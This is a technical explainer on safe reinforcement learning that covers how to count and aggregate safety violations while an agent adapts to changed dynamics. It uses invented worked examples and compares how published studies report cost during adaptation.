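# Accounting for Safety Violations While a Reinforcement Learning Agent Adapts

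## Safe adaptation and what final cost leaves out

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward, that measures progress on the task. The agent chooses actions using a policy, a rule that maps observations to actions and is usually a neural network. The agent learns by changing its policy to collect more reward. It practices in episodes, which are runs with a start and an end, such as ten seconds of a robot arm reaching for a target or 500 steps of a gripper pushing a drawer shut. The sum of the rewards over an episode is its return.

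In safe reinforcement learning, the environment gives a cost as well as a reward at each step. The cost marks unsafe behaviour, either as a flag or as an amount. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) give a simulated running robot a cost of 1 for every step above 3.2096 metres per second, and give a robot arm that works next to a coffee mug a cost equal to the number of degrees the mug tips. An episode's cost is the sum over its steps, and the cost budget, d, is the highest acceptable episode cost. People choose both the cost function and the budget. A limit on cost therefore protects against a physical hazard only if the cost captures that hazard, as Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Improves the Robot?*, a survey of self-improving robots.

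The usual formal statement of the problem is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. A CMDP consists of the possible states and actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another (the dynamics), a reward function, a cost function and a budget. The task is to find the policy π that solves

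$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C] \le d,$$

where G is the return of an episode, C is its cost, and the expectation is the average over all the episodes that π might produce. Details vary from paper to paper, and they matter to anyone comparing numbers. Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, turn the sign around, so that a policy is feasible when its constraint value is at least zero. Many definitions also discount later steps, counting them for less. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a suite of simulated robot tasks, define the constraint with discounting but then compare the plain, undiscounted episode cost with a budget of 25. The plain sum has the merit that an evaluator can read it straight off a log.

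The constraint bounds the average cost per episode. A policy that has zero cost in nine episodes out of ten and a cost of 200 in the tenth has an expected cost of 20, so it satisfies a budget of 25.

### Why a learned constraint fails after a shift

Expected cost depends on both the policy and the environment's dynamics, so a policy that stays within its cost budget d under one set of dynamics can exceed it under another, even if its weights don't change. For example, a car may learn in training to brake twenty metres before a corner because that is enough on dry asphalt. On ice, the same braking puts the car off the road. The network learned actions that kept the cost within d in the training environment, but it did not learn the constraint itself.

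A shift here means a change in the dynamics after the agent was first trained, such as a worn joint, a new surface, or the move from a simulator to a real machine. In *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm's policy in a simulator with widely varied joint behaviour and sensor noise so that it would survive the move to a real arm. For some targets, the policy still ran the arm's joints into their safety limits after the transfer.

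Coursey and colleagues removed or restored a leg of their simulated runner every million steps but kept the speed limit the same. Violations rose at the start of each new condition for all methods. In the coffee mug experiment, costs under one safe learning algorithm also jumped when the arm's job changed from closing a faucet to pushing a button, and again when the button task came up a second time. The mug result is less clear evidence about dynamics because the arm's goal, and so its reward, also changed, while the runner's goal stayed the same.

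So far the agent has only been carrying on as before. Relearning brings violations of its own. To find out what works now, the agent has to try actions whose consequences it can no longer predict, and its estimates of future cost date from the old environment. Corrections also tend to arrive late. A good illustration is A-Lag, a method from Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. It makes actions with a high predicted cost less likely, and a number λ sets how strongly. After episode k, with observed cost C_k, the method updates λ by

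$$\lambda_{k+1} = \lambda_k + \eta\,\frac{C_k - d}{B_{\max}},$$

where η is a step size, B_max is a fixed scale, and λ stays between zero and a preset maximum. In a new environment λ starts at zero. The first episode therefore runs without any explicit penalty, and λ leaves zero only once an episode has gone over budget. The violation is the signal the method learns from. Kwon and colleagues are clear that the rule does not guarantee that the agent meets the budget.

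### How adaptive methods work

Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, compared the problem to that of an experienced driver in a rental car. She does not know how this car brakes, so she starts slowly and speeds up as she learns. Researchers have tried several ways to give agents a similar competence, and many systems combine two or three of them.

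**Constrained fine-tuning** continues training in the changed environment with cost in the objective. In the Lagrangian version, the agent maximises reward minus λ times cost, where the weight λ, a Lagrange multiplier, rises when cost is over budget and falls when it is under. Constrained-update methods, such as constrained policy optimization (CPO), restrict each policy change to a small step that should keep the estimated cost within the limit. The limit can also vary. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026), fixed constraints reduced violations compared with unconstrained learning but remained vulnerable to strong changes in the environment. Constraints that tightened with the predicted conditions did better.

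With **meta-learned starting policies**, most of the learning happens before the shift. The agent practises on many related environments to learn a policy that needs only a little further learning afterwards. Khattar, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *A CMDP-within-online framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning*, proved bounds on constraint violation averaged over tasks, so violation on a single task can still exceed the average bound. Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, seek a stronger guarantee, with an update rule meant to satisfy the constraint at every step of adaptation. Ni and Kamgarpour begin with a policy that is feasible for every task in the family and blend in more rewarding policies as the agent gathers data.

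An agent can infer the new dynamics without retraining its policy. In *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2025) feed the network a growing record of its recent episodes, so its behaviour changes while its weights stay fixed. Zhang and colleagues instead retrain a set of models that predict the outcome of each action. Their agent plans using the pessimistic predictions and acts less cautiously as the models come to agree.

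A **shield** replaces an action predicted to be unsafe before the agent carries it out. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield that estimates the effects of hidden properties, such as friction and mass, from recent movements. It then draws several candidate actions from the policy, predicts where each one leads, subtracts a margin for prediction error, and discards those that no longer look safe. If it discards them all, it executes the least unsafe one, so a shielded agent can still incur cost. Zhou and colleagues recommend logging the proposed action as well as the executed one, because frequent corrections can hide an unsafe policy.

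**Penalties against forgetting** keep the policy close to the original. Elastic weight consolidation, the best-known of them, estimates how much each network weight mattered to the earlier behaviour and penalises changes to the important ones. Josifovski and colleagues added it to constrained fine-tuning and found that the penalised agent took longer to become safe where the original policy was doing badly. Instead of using a penalty, *SafeAdapt* (2026) pulls every update back into a region of weights that provably satisfies the safety specification, but the proof covers only the original task and does not extend to the changed dynamics.

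### Three methods, ten episodes

Suppose three methods each adapt the same policy to the same changed environment over ten episodes, with a budget of 25. The costs are invented.

| Method | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Final cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 80 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 28 | 28 | 28 | 28 | 28 | 28 | 28 | 28 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
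| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 150 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 20 |

The last column, final cost, is the policy's average episode cost in a separate test after adaptation has ended. In this example, it happens to match the cost of episode 10.

A ranks first by final cost, even though its first four episodes had costs of 120, 80, 50 and 30, all over budget. Those four costs don't affect its score. A would still have a final cost of 10 and rank first if they were 1,200, 800, 500 and 300, or all zero.

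### Is the adapted policy safe, or was the adapting safe?

Final cost is a reasonable measure of whether the adapted policy is safe, but it doesn't show whether the agent was safe while adapting. How much that matters depends on where the agent adapts. Tomilin and colleagues train policies for 500 million steps in a simulator. Their main results give the finished policy's cost, averaged over 128 test episodes, and an appendix covers violations during training. That priority is sensible in a simulator, where collisions hurt nobody. Zhang and colleagues call the opposite case "safety-critical adaptation", in which the agent first trains where failure is harmless and then adapts where failure has serious consequences.

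Papers do not always report the cost incurred during adaptation. In their reaching task, Josifovski and colleagues plotted cost throughout adaptation, both in simulation and on the real arm. For a harder grasping task, in which a collision stops the robot and incurs a large one-time penalty, they tabulated results only for the policies before and after ten updates of ten episodes each. On the real robot, the average cost per step fell from 0.1 to zero, and successful grasps rose from 20% to 60%. These results are good evidence about the adapted policy, but the table omits the hundred episodes of adaptation. Some of those episodes probably ended in collisions, since adaptation started from the policy that was incurring cost, but the table does not show how many.

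Late measurement can also hide differences between methods. In *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the methods' violation rates differ early in training and move closer together later. Some of that narrowing may be arithmetic, because the plotted rate is a running average, in which an early gap shrinks as episodes accumulate even if the difference in total violations stays the same. Either way, an evaluator who looked only at the end would have seen little difference between the methods. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend testing immediately after updates, which reveals failures that averages over the final policy hide.

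Theorists have drawn the same line more sharply. Ni and Kamgarpour observe that an earlier method, by Cho and Sun, guarantees that the adapted policy satisfies the new task's constraint but does not address safety on the way there. Their own standard, safe exploration, requires every policy in the sequence π₁, …, π_K that the algorithm runs in the new environment to be feasible. Moeini and colleagues write a similar demand into the problem itself, with one constraint for each test episode k:

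$$\mathbb{E}[C_k] \le d \quad \text{for all } k = 1, \dots, K.$$

A method can fail this condition in episode 1 and meet it in episode K, and its final cost would look the same as if it had never failed. Checking the earlier episodes requires a record of cost over the whole adaptation period. This period includes all interaction with the changed environment, from the shift to an end point the evaluator fixed in advance.

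## Deciding which violations belong to the adaptation period

Two evaluators can watch the same agent adapt and report different numbers of violations because one started counting later or left out some episodes. An evaluator should set the counting rules before seeing any results, since several of these rules can reverse a comparison between methods.

### Where the count starts

The count starts at the first step under the new dynamics, whether or not the agent has detected a change. An agent that relies on a detector keeps following its old policy until the detector fires, and violations during that delay count too. If method A's detector in the ten-episode example fired at the end of episode 3, a log that began there would omit costs of 120, 80 and 50, which make up 250 of A's total of 355.

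According to *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, the critical risk often arises while the agent is detecting, interpreting and adapting to a change. The paper's experiments don't test slow detection, though, because the detector reads traffic density, driver aggressiveness and sensor noise from the driving simulator. A real car would have to infer them, and could keep violating safety constraints in the meantime.

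Josifovski and colleagues have no automatic detector for changes in the system, which they list as a limitation. They know when their policy moves onto the real arm, so they can begin adapting at once. If a joint wore down in a factory, somebody would have to notice before adaptation began, and any violations up to that point would belong in the count.

Gradual wear has no obvious first step, so the evaluator has to choose a start for the adaptation period and state it. Too early is better than too late, because an early start adds some ordinary episodes, while a late one permanently leaves out violations. A change in the middle of an episode is also awkward. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) avoid this in *Context-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Environments* by changing the dynamics only at the start of an episode. Where that isn't possible, the log should mark the step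 of the change, and the total should include only the violations after it.

### Where the count ends

The adaptation period should end after a number of environment steps that is fixed in advance and the same for every method. Steps are a better unit than episodes because episodes vary in length, and the term can mean different things. Zhang and colleagues allow ten adaptation episodes in three of their tasks, where an episode is a single run. They allow fifteen in the fourth, where a simulated hand rotates two balls in its palm. An episode in that task is 35 runs, so the hand could drop a ball in any of 525 runs.

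Using different end points for different methods can hide much of the learning. Chen and colleagues plot their own method's violation rate throughout adaptation. For one rival, projection-based constrained policy optimization, they plot only its best average performance after convergence, because it needs far more samples. This keeps the plot readable, but it leaves out every violation that occurred before the rival converged, as well as the extra time it had.

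The adaptation period should be long enough for slow methods to settle and short enough to resemble real use. Josifovski and colleagues give the arm 100 episodes of at most ten seconds for each target, or up to about 17 minutes of movement. In a transfer experiment by Tomilin and colleagues, the agent spends half of its 500 million steps learning to respect a cost limit. At 0.02 seconds per step, that would take their simulated two-link arm about 58 days without a pause. Over a period that long, a burst of violations in the first hour would hardly affect the average.

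It is tempting to stop counting once the agent has become safe. Time to safety is the first episode from which m episodes in a row stay within budget:

$$T_m = \min\{k : C_k \le d,\ C_{k+1} \le d,\ \dots,\ C_{k+m-1} \le d\}.$$

This number is useful to report, but it is a bad point at which to stop counting violations. With a budget of 25 and m = 3, method C from the ten-episode example reaches safety in episode 1, because its first three episodes each have a cost of 5. A count that stopped there would leave out its later episode with a cost of 150. Method A reaches safety in episode 5. Method B never does, because its cost is always 28, so its count would include every small overrun until the experiment ended.

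The choice of m can also change the ranking. Setting m = 5 reverses the order of A and C, because A still reaches safety in episode 5 but C doesn't reach it until episode 6. Short runs are also easy to get by luck. A policy with an independent 10% chance of going over budget in each episode has a 73% chance of staying within budget for three episodes in a row, and a 12% chance for twenty.

An agent can look safe at first because it can't do anything yet. In one comparison by Chen and colleagues, a simulated robot had to feed a patient without touching them, and its violation rate jumped early in training. They attribute the jump to the robot having to learn to control its arm before it could get near the patient. A count that stopped after the first few safe episodes would have missed the jump.

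The evaluator should report how many seeds, if any, never reach safety within the period, because averaging over only the successful seeds makes an unreliable method look fast.

### Which episodes count

Violations in a simulator should be counted separately from those in the target environment. Zhang and colleagues let their agents fail freely during pretraining. Chen and colleagues switch the constraints off at that stage so that their models can learn from plenty of unsafe data. Adding those failures to the target environment's total would penalise a method for training where nobody could get hurt.

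The results should still list pretraining separately, because methods may have had different amounts of it. Zhang and colleagues gave one baseline 1,500 times as many pretraining episodes as their own method because the baseline would not train stably on fewer. This favours the baseline, so it doesn't undermine their result, but a reader who saw only the ten adaptation episodes would not know about the difference.

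Sometimes a simulator replaces the target. Josifovski and colleagues ran adaptation both on the real arm and in a simulation matched to it, and reported the two separately. Zhou and colleagues give good reasons to keep them separate. A simulator only approximates contact and motion, and nobody can simply rerun or roll back a failed physical trial.

In the target environment, some episodes collect data for learning and others only test the policy. The difference matters because the agent takes random actions while learning, and most experimenters reduce or turn these off for tests. Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, train an agent to cross a set of rooms while avoiding cells that add a cost of 1 per step. Even late in training, the agent picks a random action with probability 0.25. A random action next to one of these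 cells can cause a violation that would not happen in a test without random actions.

Total adaptation cost should therefore include the cost of the learning episodes. Tomilin and colleagues measure violation during training, but they compute it by evaluating the policy's cost at points along the way. The evaluated cost can be lower than the cost of the episodes from which the policy learned.

Safety violations during test episodes do no physical damage in a simulator, but they can on a robot. An arm that hits its stand is damaged as much during a test as during learning. On hardware, the evaluator should therefore log violations from both and label each as testing or learning.

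### Early termination

Many environments end an episode at the first serious violation, which lowers the count because the agent can't commit any more violations in that episode. If each unsafe step counts as one violation, a car that leaves the road and drives on for 50 steps has 50 violations, while a car that the simulator stops at the kerb has one.

In Zhang and colleagues' adaptation runs, a catastrophe ends the run, so each run contains at most one. On their pole-balancing task, nearly all methods failed in every adaptation episode once the pole was 1.5 or longer. Their own agent kept the pole up longer before failing, but that improvement shows up only in the reward, because a failure at step 5 and a failure at step 150 each count as one catastrophe.

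Josifovski and colleagues deal with this by charging for the time that remains. When the arm reaches a joint limit at step t of an episode of T steps, the episode stops and the cost is

$$c_t = \ell_t\,(T - t),$$

where ℓ_t is the distance between the arm's tip and its target. With T = 100 and a distance of 0.3, stopping at step 20 costs 24 and stopping at step 90 costs 3. Early failures are no longer cheap. However, the charge depends on how far the arm was from its target, which has little to do with the danger. An arm that runs into its joint limit right beside the target pays almost nothing.

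A simpler remedy is to leave the cost function unchanged and report terminations separately, with the number of steps before each one. It also helps to fix the length of the adaptation period in steps, because an agent that crashes early then has to start again and can crash again before the period ends.

### Repeated shifts

When the environment keeps changing, adaptation periods can overlap. Suppose the dynamics change at step 0 and again at step 60,000, and the evaluator allows 100,000 steps after each change. Steps 60,000 to 100,000 then fall into both periods, and adding the two totals counts the violations in those steps twice. It is better to end a period at the next shift if that comes before the 100,000 steps are up. All methods face the same schedule of shifts, so each period is still the same length for every method.

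Chen and colleagues draw new dynamics for every episode, so an adaptation period cannot last longer than one episode. For a design like that, totaling violations over the whole run makes more sense than totaling them per shift.

How an agent copes with one shift also depends on what it learned from the previous one. Josifovski and colleagues gave their arm a new target after every ten updates. On the real arm, the version that trained on cost but had no penalty against forgetting started each new target with a much worse reward than the other versions. The new targets changed the goal, not the dynamics, but the same could happen if joints wore out one after another. A single average over all shifts would hide this effect, so the results should list the shifts in order.

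### The frozen baseline

To tell how many violations came from the shift itself and how many from relearning, the evaluator needs both a careful count and a frozen baseline, which is the original policy run in the changed environment without further learning.

Suppose the original policy's cost was 12 per episode before the shift and is 40 after it. The table compares this policy with method A, again using invented numbers.

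| Episode | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy, before the shift | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 120 |
| Frozen baseline, after the shift | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 400 |
| Method A, after the shift | 120 | 80 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 355 |
| A minus frozen baseline | 80 | 40 | 10 | −10 | −20 | −25 | −30 | −30 | −30 | −30 | −45 |

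The shift alone adds 280 violations, the difference between 400 and 120. Learning adds another 130 in the first three episodes, when A does worse than the policy it started from. It then prevents 175 over the other seven, for a net reduction of 45.

That reduction in cost depends on where the adaptation period ends. A's cumulative cost is 15 higher than the frozen baseline's after eight episodes, but 15 lower after nine. An evaluator who could choose the end point afterwards could report either that learning had increased the cost or that it had reduced it.

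Josifovski and colleagues include a frozen policy as a baseline, which they call zero-shot transfer. Two versions that kept learning from reward alone sped up, overshot their targets and hit the joint limits, as the frozen policy had for some targets, and they didn't recover. Two versions that also learned from cost ended up with less cost than the frozen policy on the targets they had practised. Without the baseline, a reader could not tell whether the reward-only versions had brought their violations from the simulator or learned them on the arm.

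A few details decide whether the comparison is fair:

- The frozen policy should face the same starting positions as the adapting agent, over enough episodes to give a steady average. The split is a difference between averages, so it can't say which particular collision was due to learning.
- The frozen policy should run without exploratory actions, so that the cost of exploring counts as a cost of learning.
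- Freezing the weights changes nothing for an agent that adapts through its record of recent episodes, so the evaluator has to clear the record before each episode instead.
- After a second or third shift, it is worth freezing the policy as it stood just before that shift as well. The original policy shows what all the learning so far has achieved, and the later copy isolates the latest round.

Running a frozen policy on real hardware is hazardous if the robot keeps hitting things, so most of the baseline can come from a simulation matched to the robot, with a few real episodes as a check.

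### What to log at each step

An evaluator can't recover most of these distinctions from an average. They need a record of each step, with the following fields.

| Field | Use |
|---|---|
| Method, seed and policy version | Links a violation to one run and one update |
| Simulator or target, and the dynamics in force | Separates pretraining from adaptation and marks the true time of the shift |
| Steps since the shift, episode number, step within the episode | Fixes the start and end, and gives time to safety |
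| Purpose of the episode: learning, test or frozen baseline | Keeps test episodes from diluting the cost of learning |
| Whether the agent has detected the shift | Gives the detection delay and its cost |
| Proposed action and executed action | Shows how often a shield stepped in |
| Reward, and each cost signal separately, without discounting | Allows any later total |
| The physical quantity behind the cost, such as speed or distance | Allows a new calculation with a different threshold |
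| The limit the agent is training with, and the budget d | Keeps the two apart |
| Whether the episode ended, and why | Distinguishes success, time running out and a crash |

The training limit needs its own field because it can change partway through an experiment. Cho and Sun (2023), in *Constrained Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Safety Guarantee with Differentiable Convex Programming*, train a simulated car with a cost limit of 10 and then test it with a limit of 5. Josifovski and colleagues cut the limit to a tenth of its earlier value when adaptation begins, to discourage unsafe exploration. In both cases, a cost between the old and new limits violates only the new one. The evaluator should judge all agents against the same d, whatever limits they train with.

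### What published studies count

Six studies of adaptation show how far practice varies. The table gives the cost results that each one reports after the change.

| Study | What changes | What the authors report | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Pole length, car width, ball size or a disabled joint | Total catastrophes over 10 or 15 adaptation episodes, and the running total | How severe each one was; worst episode |
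| Chen and colleagues | Masses and pole length, or a patient's movements | A curve of the share of unsafe steps during adaptation; maps of it afterwards | Total; worst episode; one rival's learning phase |
| Cho and Sun | Layout of the task and, in one case, the cost limit | A curve of mean cost on unseen tasks | Total; worst episode |
| Josifovski and colleagues, reaching | Simulator to real arm, then a series of targets | A curve of mean cost per step; cost after adaptation; frozen baseline | Total; worst episode |
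| Josifovski and colleagues, grasping | Simulator to real arm | Final cost only, with a frozen baseline | All 100 episodes of adaptation |
| Girstl and colleagues | Where the costly cells lie | A curve of the share of episodes that reach the goal within budget | Amount of cost; total; worst episode |
| Tomilin and colleagues, transfer | From ignoring cost to limiting it, on the same task | Cost after transfer, against the budget | Total over the second half of training; worst episode |

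Only Zhang and colleagues, the earliest of the six, give a total for the adaptation period, which fits their idea of safety-critical adaptation. The main weakness of their count is the limit of one catastrophe per run.

A curve is much better than a single final number because it shows when the violations happened. But a reader can't always recover the total from it, and averaging over seeds flattens the peaks. Cho and Sun average over three seeds. If an episode had a cost of 90 on one seed and zero on the other two, the curve would show 30. The error bars would widen at that point, but they would not show the 90.

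Girstl and colleagues state unusually clearly which steps are for learning and which are for testing. They train for 500,000 steps, test for 100,000, move the costly cells, and then alternate between learning and testing, with all networks and parameters frozen during each test. However, their schedule gives no steps to the first adjustment after the move, in which they refit only the part of the network that predicts reward and cost. That adjustment and the test that follows both start at step 600,000. If the refit needed any interaction with the new layout, that interaction is not counted. Their measure also does not distinguish an episode with a cost of 6 from one with a cost of 600, since both exceed the budget of 5, and it penalizes a safe episode that fails to reach the goal.

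Tomilin and colleagues start their transfer experiment with a policy that has learned to ignore cost, then continue training it with a safe learning algorithm. On the hardest version of their arm-reaching task, all but one of the algorithms still exceeded the cost budget after transfer. One would expect many violations during this second phase of training, but they don't report a total. They could have, because elsewhere in the paper they add up violations over training for policies that learned from scratch.

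Their experiment and those of Girstl and colleagues and Cho and Sun also involve a "shift" only in a loose sense, since they change the costs, the layout or the objective but not the robot's own dynamics. The same accounting rules apply, but the results are less informative about how an agent copes with a worn joint or an icy road.

Six studies that were not chosen at random can't show how common it is to report only final cost. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes earlier adaptation methods as focused mainly on recovering performance and not on proactive safety. That judgement about the methods' aims may well be right, but it doesn't establish how papers report cost.

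## Adding up cost over the adaptation period

After deciding which steps count, the evaluator has to reduce the log to one or two comparable numbers. The obvious one is total adaptation cost, the sum of all cost in the period. Researchers also use the cost per step, the share of episodes over budget, the average size of a violation, and the average excess as a fraction of the budget. The table applies these measures to the three invented methods, with a budget of 25 and episodes of 1,000 steps.

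| Measure | Unit | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total adaptation cost | cost | 355 | 280 | 210 |
| Cost rate | cost per step | 0.0355 | 0.028 | 0.021 |
| Share of episodes over budget | none | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Mean excess among violating episodes | cost per violating episode | 45 | 3 | 125 |
| Total excess cost | cost | 180 | 30 | 125 |
| CumViol | fraction of the budget | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.50 |

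C looks best on the total, the rate and the share, and B looks best on the three measures of excess. A, which had the lowest final cost, isn't best on any of these six measures.

### Total cost and cost per step

If the adaptation period has T steps and K episodes, and c_t is the cost at step t, the total adaptation cost is

$$C_{\text{total}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t = \sum_{k=1}^{K} C_k.$$

The total is in whatever unit the cost function uses. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, A's total of 355 means 355 unsafe steps. In the coffee mug task, the total would be the degrees of tilt summed over the steps, so it makes no sense to add totals from different tasks.

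The total is a good measure of harm when each unit of cost does about as much damage as any other. It doesn't show how the cost is spread across episodes. C's total of 210 includes 150 from a single episode, but a method with a cost of 21 in every episode would have the same total.

The total also depends on the length of the period. Suppose A, B and C continue at their final costs of 10, 28 and 20 per episode. After 25 episodes the totals are 505 for A, 700 for B and 510 for C, so A has gone from the highest total to the lowest.

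Ray, Achiam and Amodei wanted a measure that could compare runs of different lengths. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), they proposed the cost rate, which is the total divided by the number of steps:

$$\rho = \frac{C_{\text{total}}}{T}.$$

At the time, researchers had no agreed measure. Some compared learning curves by eye and preferred those with fewer or smaller spikes, while others counted how often the agent entered an unwanted state. Ray and colleagues argued that the measure should cover everything the agent did while learning, not only its behaviour in separate tests.

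Their benchmark, Safety Gym, simulates robots that move around obstacles and incur a cost of 1 for each unsafe step. With episodes of 1,000 steps and a budget of 25, the average episode stays within budget if the cost rate is at most 25/1,000, or 0.025. C passes at 0.021 despite an episode with a cost of 150, because its low-cost episodes offset it. Ray and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem, which is that a run whose cost fluctuates widely can have the same rate as a steady one.

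A low rate can also mean a very large number of violations. Ray and colleagues trained their simpler robots for 10 million steps. At a rate of 0.025, that many steps would include 250,000 unsafe ones. The evaluator should always report the number of steps alongside the rate.

The cost rate falls whenever the added steps have a lower average cost than the steps so far. If A continues at a cost of 10 per episode, its rate is 0.0355 after ten episodes, 0.0228 after twenty and 0.0126 after a hundred. A therefore goes from failing the 0.025 test to passing it easily just because the experiment runs longer, although its four bad episodes have not changed. Ray and colleagues warned that a much longer run could "average away" bad early behaviour.

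One remedy is to compute the rate over shorter windows. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* includes a rolling violation rate as well as the running average, and the rolling rate shows bursts of violations when the agent meets unfamiliar conditions. A's rate is 0.06 over the first five episodes and 0.011 over the last five, while B's is 0.028 in both halves.

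Episodes of different lengths cause another problem. Suppose one episode lasts 10 steps and another 990, and each has five unsafe steps. Pooling all the steps gives a rate of 10 in 1,000, or 1%. Averaging the two episodes' rates gives about 25%, because the short episode gets as much weight as the long one. *SafeManip* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, measures exposure to unsafe states by averaging the episodes' rates. This is reasonable if each episode is a separate job, but the result isn't comparable with the cost rate as Ray and colleagues define it.

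Papers also use different names for this measure. *SafeDreamer* (2023) uses the same formula and calls it the cost rate. *State-Wise Safe Reinforcement Learning With Pixel Observations* (2023) calls it "Cost Regret" and describes it as the total violations accumulated in training, even though the formula divides by the number of steps.

### The rate in training beside the rate in testing

An early comparison shows how much a final test can leave out. In *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained five safe learning methods on six simulated tasks and reported the percentage of unsafe steps both in tests of the final policy and over all of training. In one task, a cart has to balance a pole without exceeding a limit on angular velocity. The table gives the results for three of the safe methods and an agent that ignored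 cost.

| Method | Unsafe steps in testing | Unsafe steps in training |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 12.89% | 20.01% |
| Recovery RL | 0.10% | 16.63% |
| Lagrangian | 0.03% | 9.05% |
| Feasible Actor-Critic | 0.02% | 2.07% |

Recovery RL switches to a separate recovery policy when the predicted risk is too high. Feasible Actor-Critic is a Lagrangian method that learns a different penalty weight for each state. In testing, all three safe methods were nearly perfect. But during training, Recovery RL had eight times as many unsafe steps as Feasible Actor-Critic, and almost as many as the agent with no constraint.

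The training rate can't replace the test rate either. In another task, a four-legged robot has to run without breaking a speed limit. About 8% of training steps were unsafe with the Lagrangian method, Recovery RL and Safety Layer, but their final policies had rates of 27% (±14 points), 15% and 13%, respectively. The training rates were probably lower because a robot that hasn't yet learned to run can't break a speed limit.

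These agents learned from scratch, so the percentages don't predict what would happen after a shift. Also, the study's stated aim was a safe final policy, not training without violations. But the reason for reporting both figures applies equally to adaptation.

Ray and colleagues' results show a similar gap, although part of it comes from how they define the two measures. They compared each method with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard learning algorithm that ignored cost. Averaged over 18 environments, the Lagrangian version of PPO ended training with 2.6% of PPO's excess cost (cost above the budget), but its cost rate over training was 24.5% of PPO's. The cost rate includes all cost, so even a method that never went over budget could have a substantial rate.

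Dividing by a reference method's total cost in this way lets us average over tasks with different costs. After a shift, the frozen baseline is a natural reference. A's total of 355 is 89% of the frozen baseline's 400. The ratio is unstable when the baseline has almost no cost, so reports should also include the raw totals.

### How often episodes go over budget

The share of episodes over budget is

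$$V = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[C_k > d],$$

where the bracket equals 1 if the episode's cost exceeds the budget and 0 otherwise. It is easy to explain to somebody who has never seen the cost function: four of A's ten episodes went over budget.

Like the measure that Girstl and colleagues use, though, V ignores the size of a violation. *SafeManip* similarly warns that its own version of this measure treats one brief lapse like a sustained violation. V is also sensitive to the exact budget. B's costs are all 28, so raising the budget from 25 to 28 lowers its share from 1.0 to zero, while A's share stays at 0.4.

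The evaluator should check how a paper defines violation rate. In *CSPO* (2026), a paper on a safe learning algorithm, violation frequency is the share of training epochs whose average episode cost exceeds the limit, counted only after the first 30% of the training budget. Starting the count that late is a poor fit for adaptation, though it may be a fair test of stability late in training. Leaving out the first three of the ten episodes would lower A's share from 0.4 to one in seven, the same as C's. Averaging over epochs can also hide violations. If all ten episodes formed one epoch, C's average cost would be 21 and it would have no violations.

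A running count of violating episodes shows when violations occurred during adaptation. In *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021) plotted such counts for an agent that plans with a learned model of its environment. The agent adds a penalty to the predicted cost of an action where the model is uncertain, and adjusts the penalty according to the real costs it incurs. In a car-racing task, the cost budget was zero, so a single skid put an episode over budget. Because exploration was bound to cause violations at first, Ma and colleagues judged safety by the slope of the curve, where a flatter slope means fewer new violations.

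The slope between two points on the curve is the share of episodes over budget between them. A's count climbs to 4 and then stays level, B's climbs by one every episode, and C's rises once, at episode 5. The final slope shows that A has stopped violating the budget, but an evaluator also needs the curve's height to see that A violated it four times first.

The cumulative violation count can stay flat even when an agent hasn't learned its task. In the car-racing results, the Lagrangian version of PPO had accumulated an average of 101.3 violating episodes after 200,000 steps and the same number after a million, but its average return was −3.2, worse than the 3.9 of a random policy. Ma and colleagues sensibly compared slopes only among versions of their agent that had learned to drive.

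Violation counts should also be divided by the number of episodes run. On a simulated running robot, Ma and colleagues' agent had 1.7 violating episodes out of 100, and the Lagrangian method had 108 out of 1,000. The shares are 1.7% and 10.8%, about a sixfold difference, while the raw counts differ 64-fold. Ma and colleagues ran the Lagrangian method for longer because it needed the extra episodes to reach a similar return.

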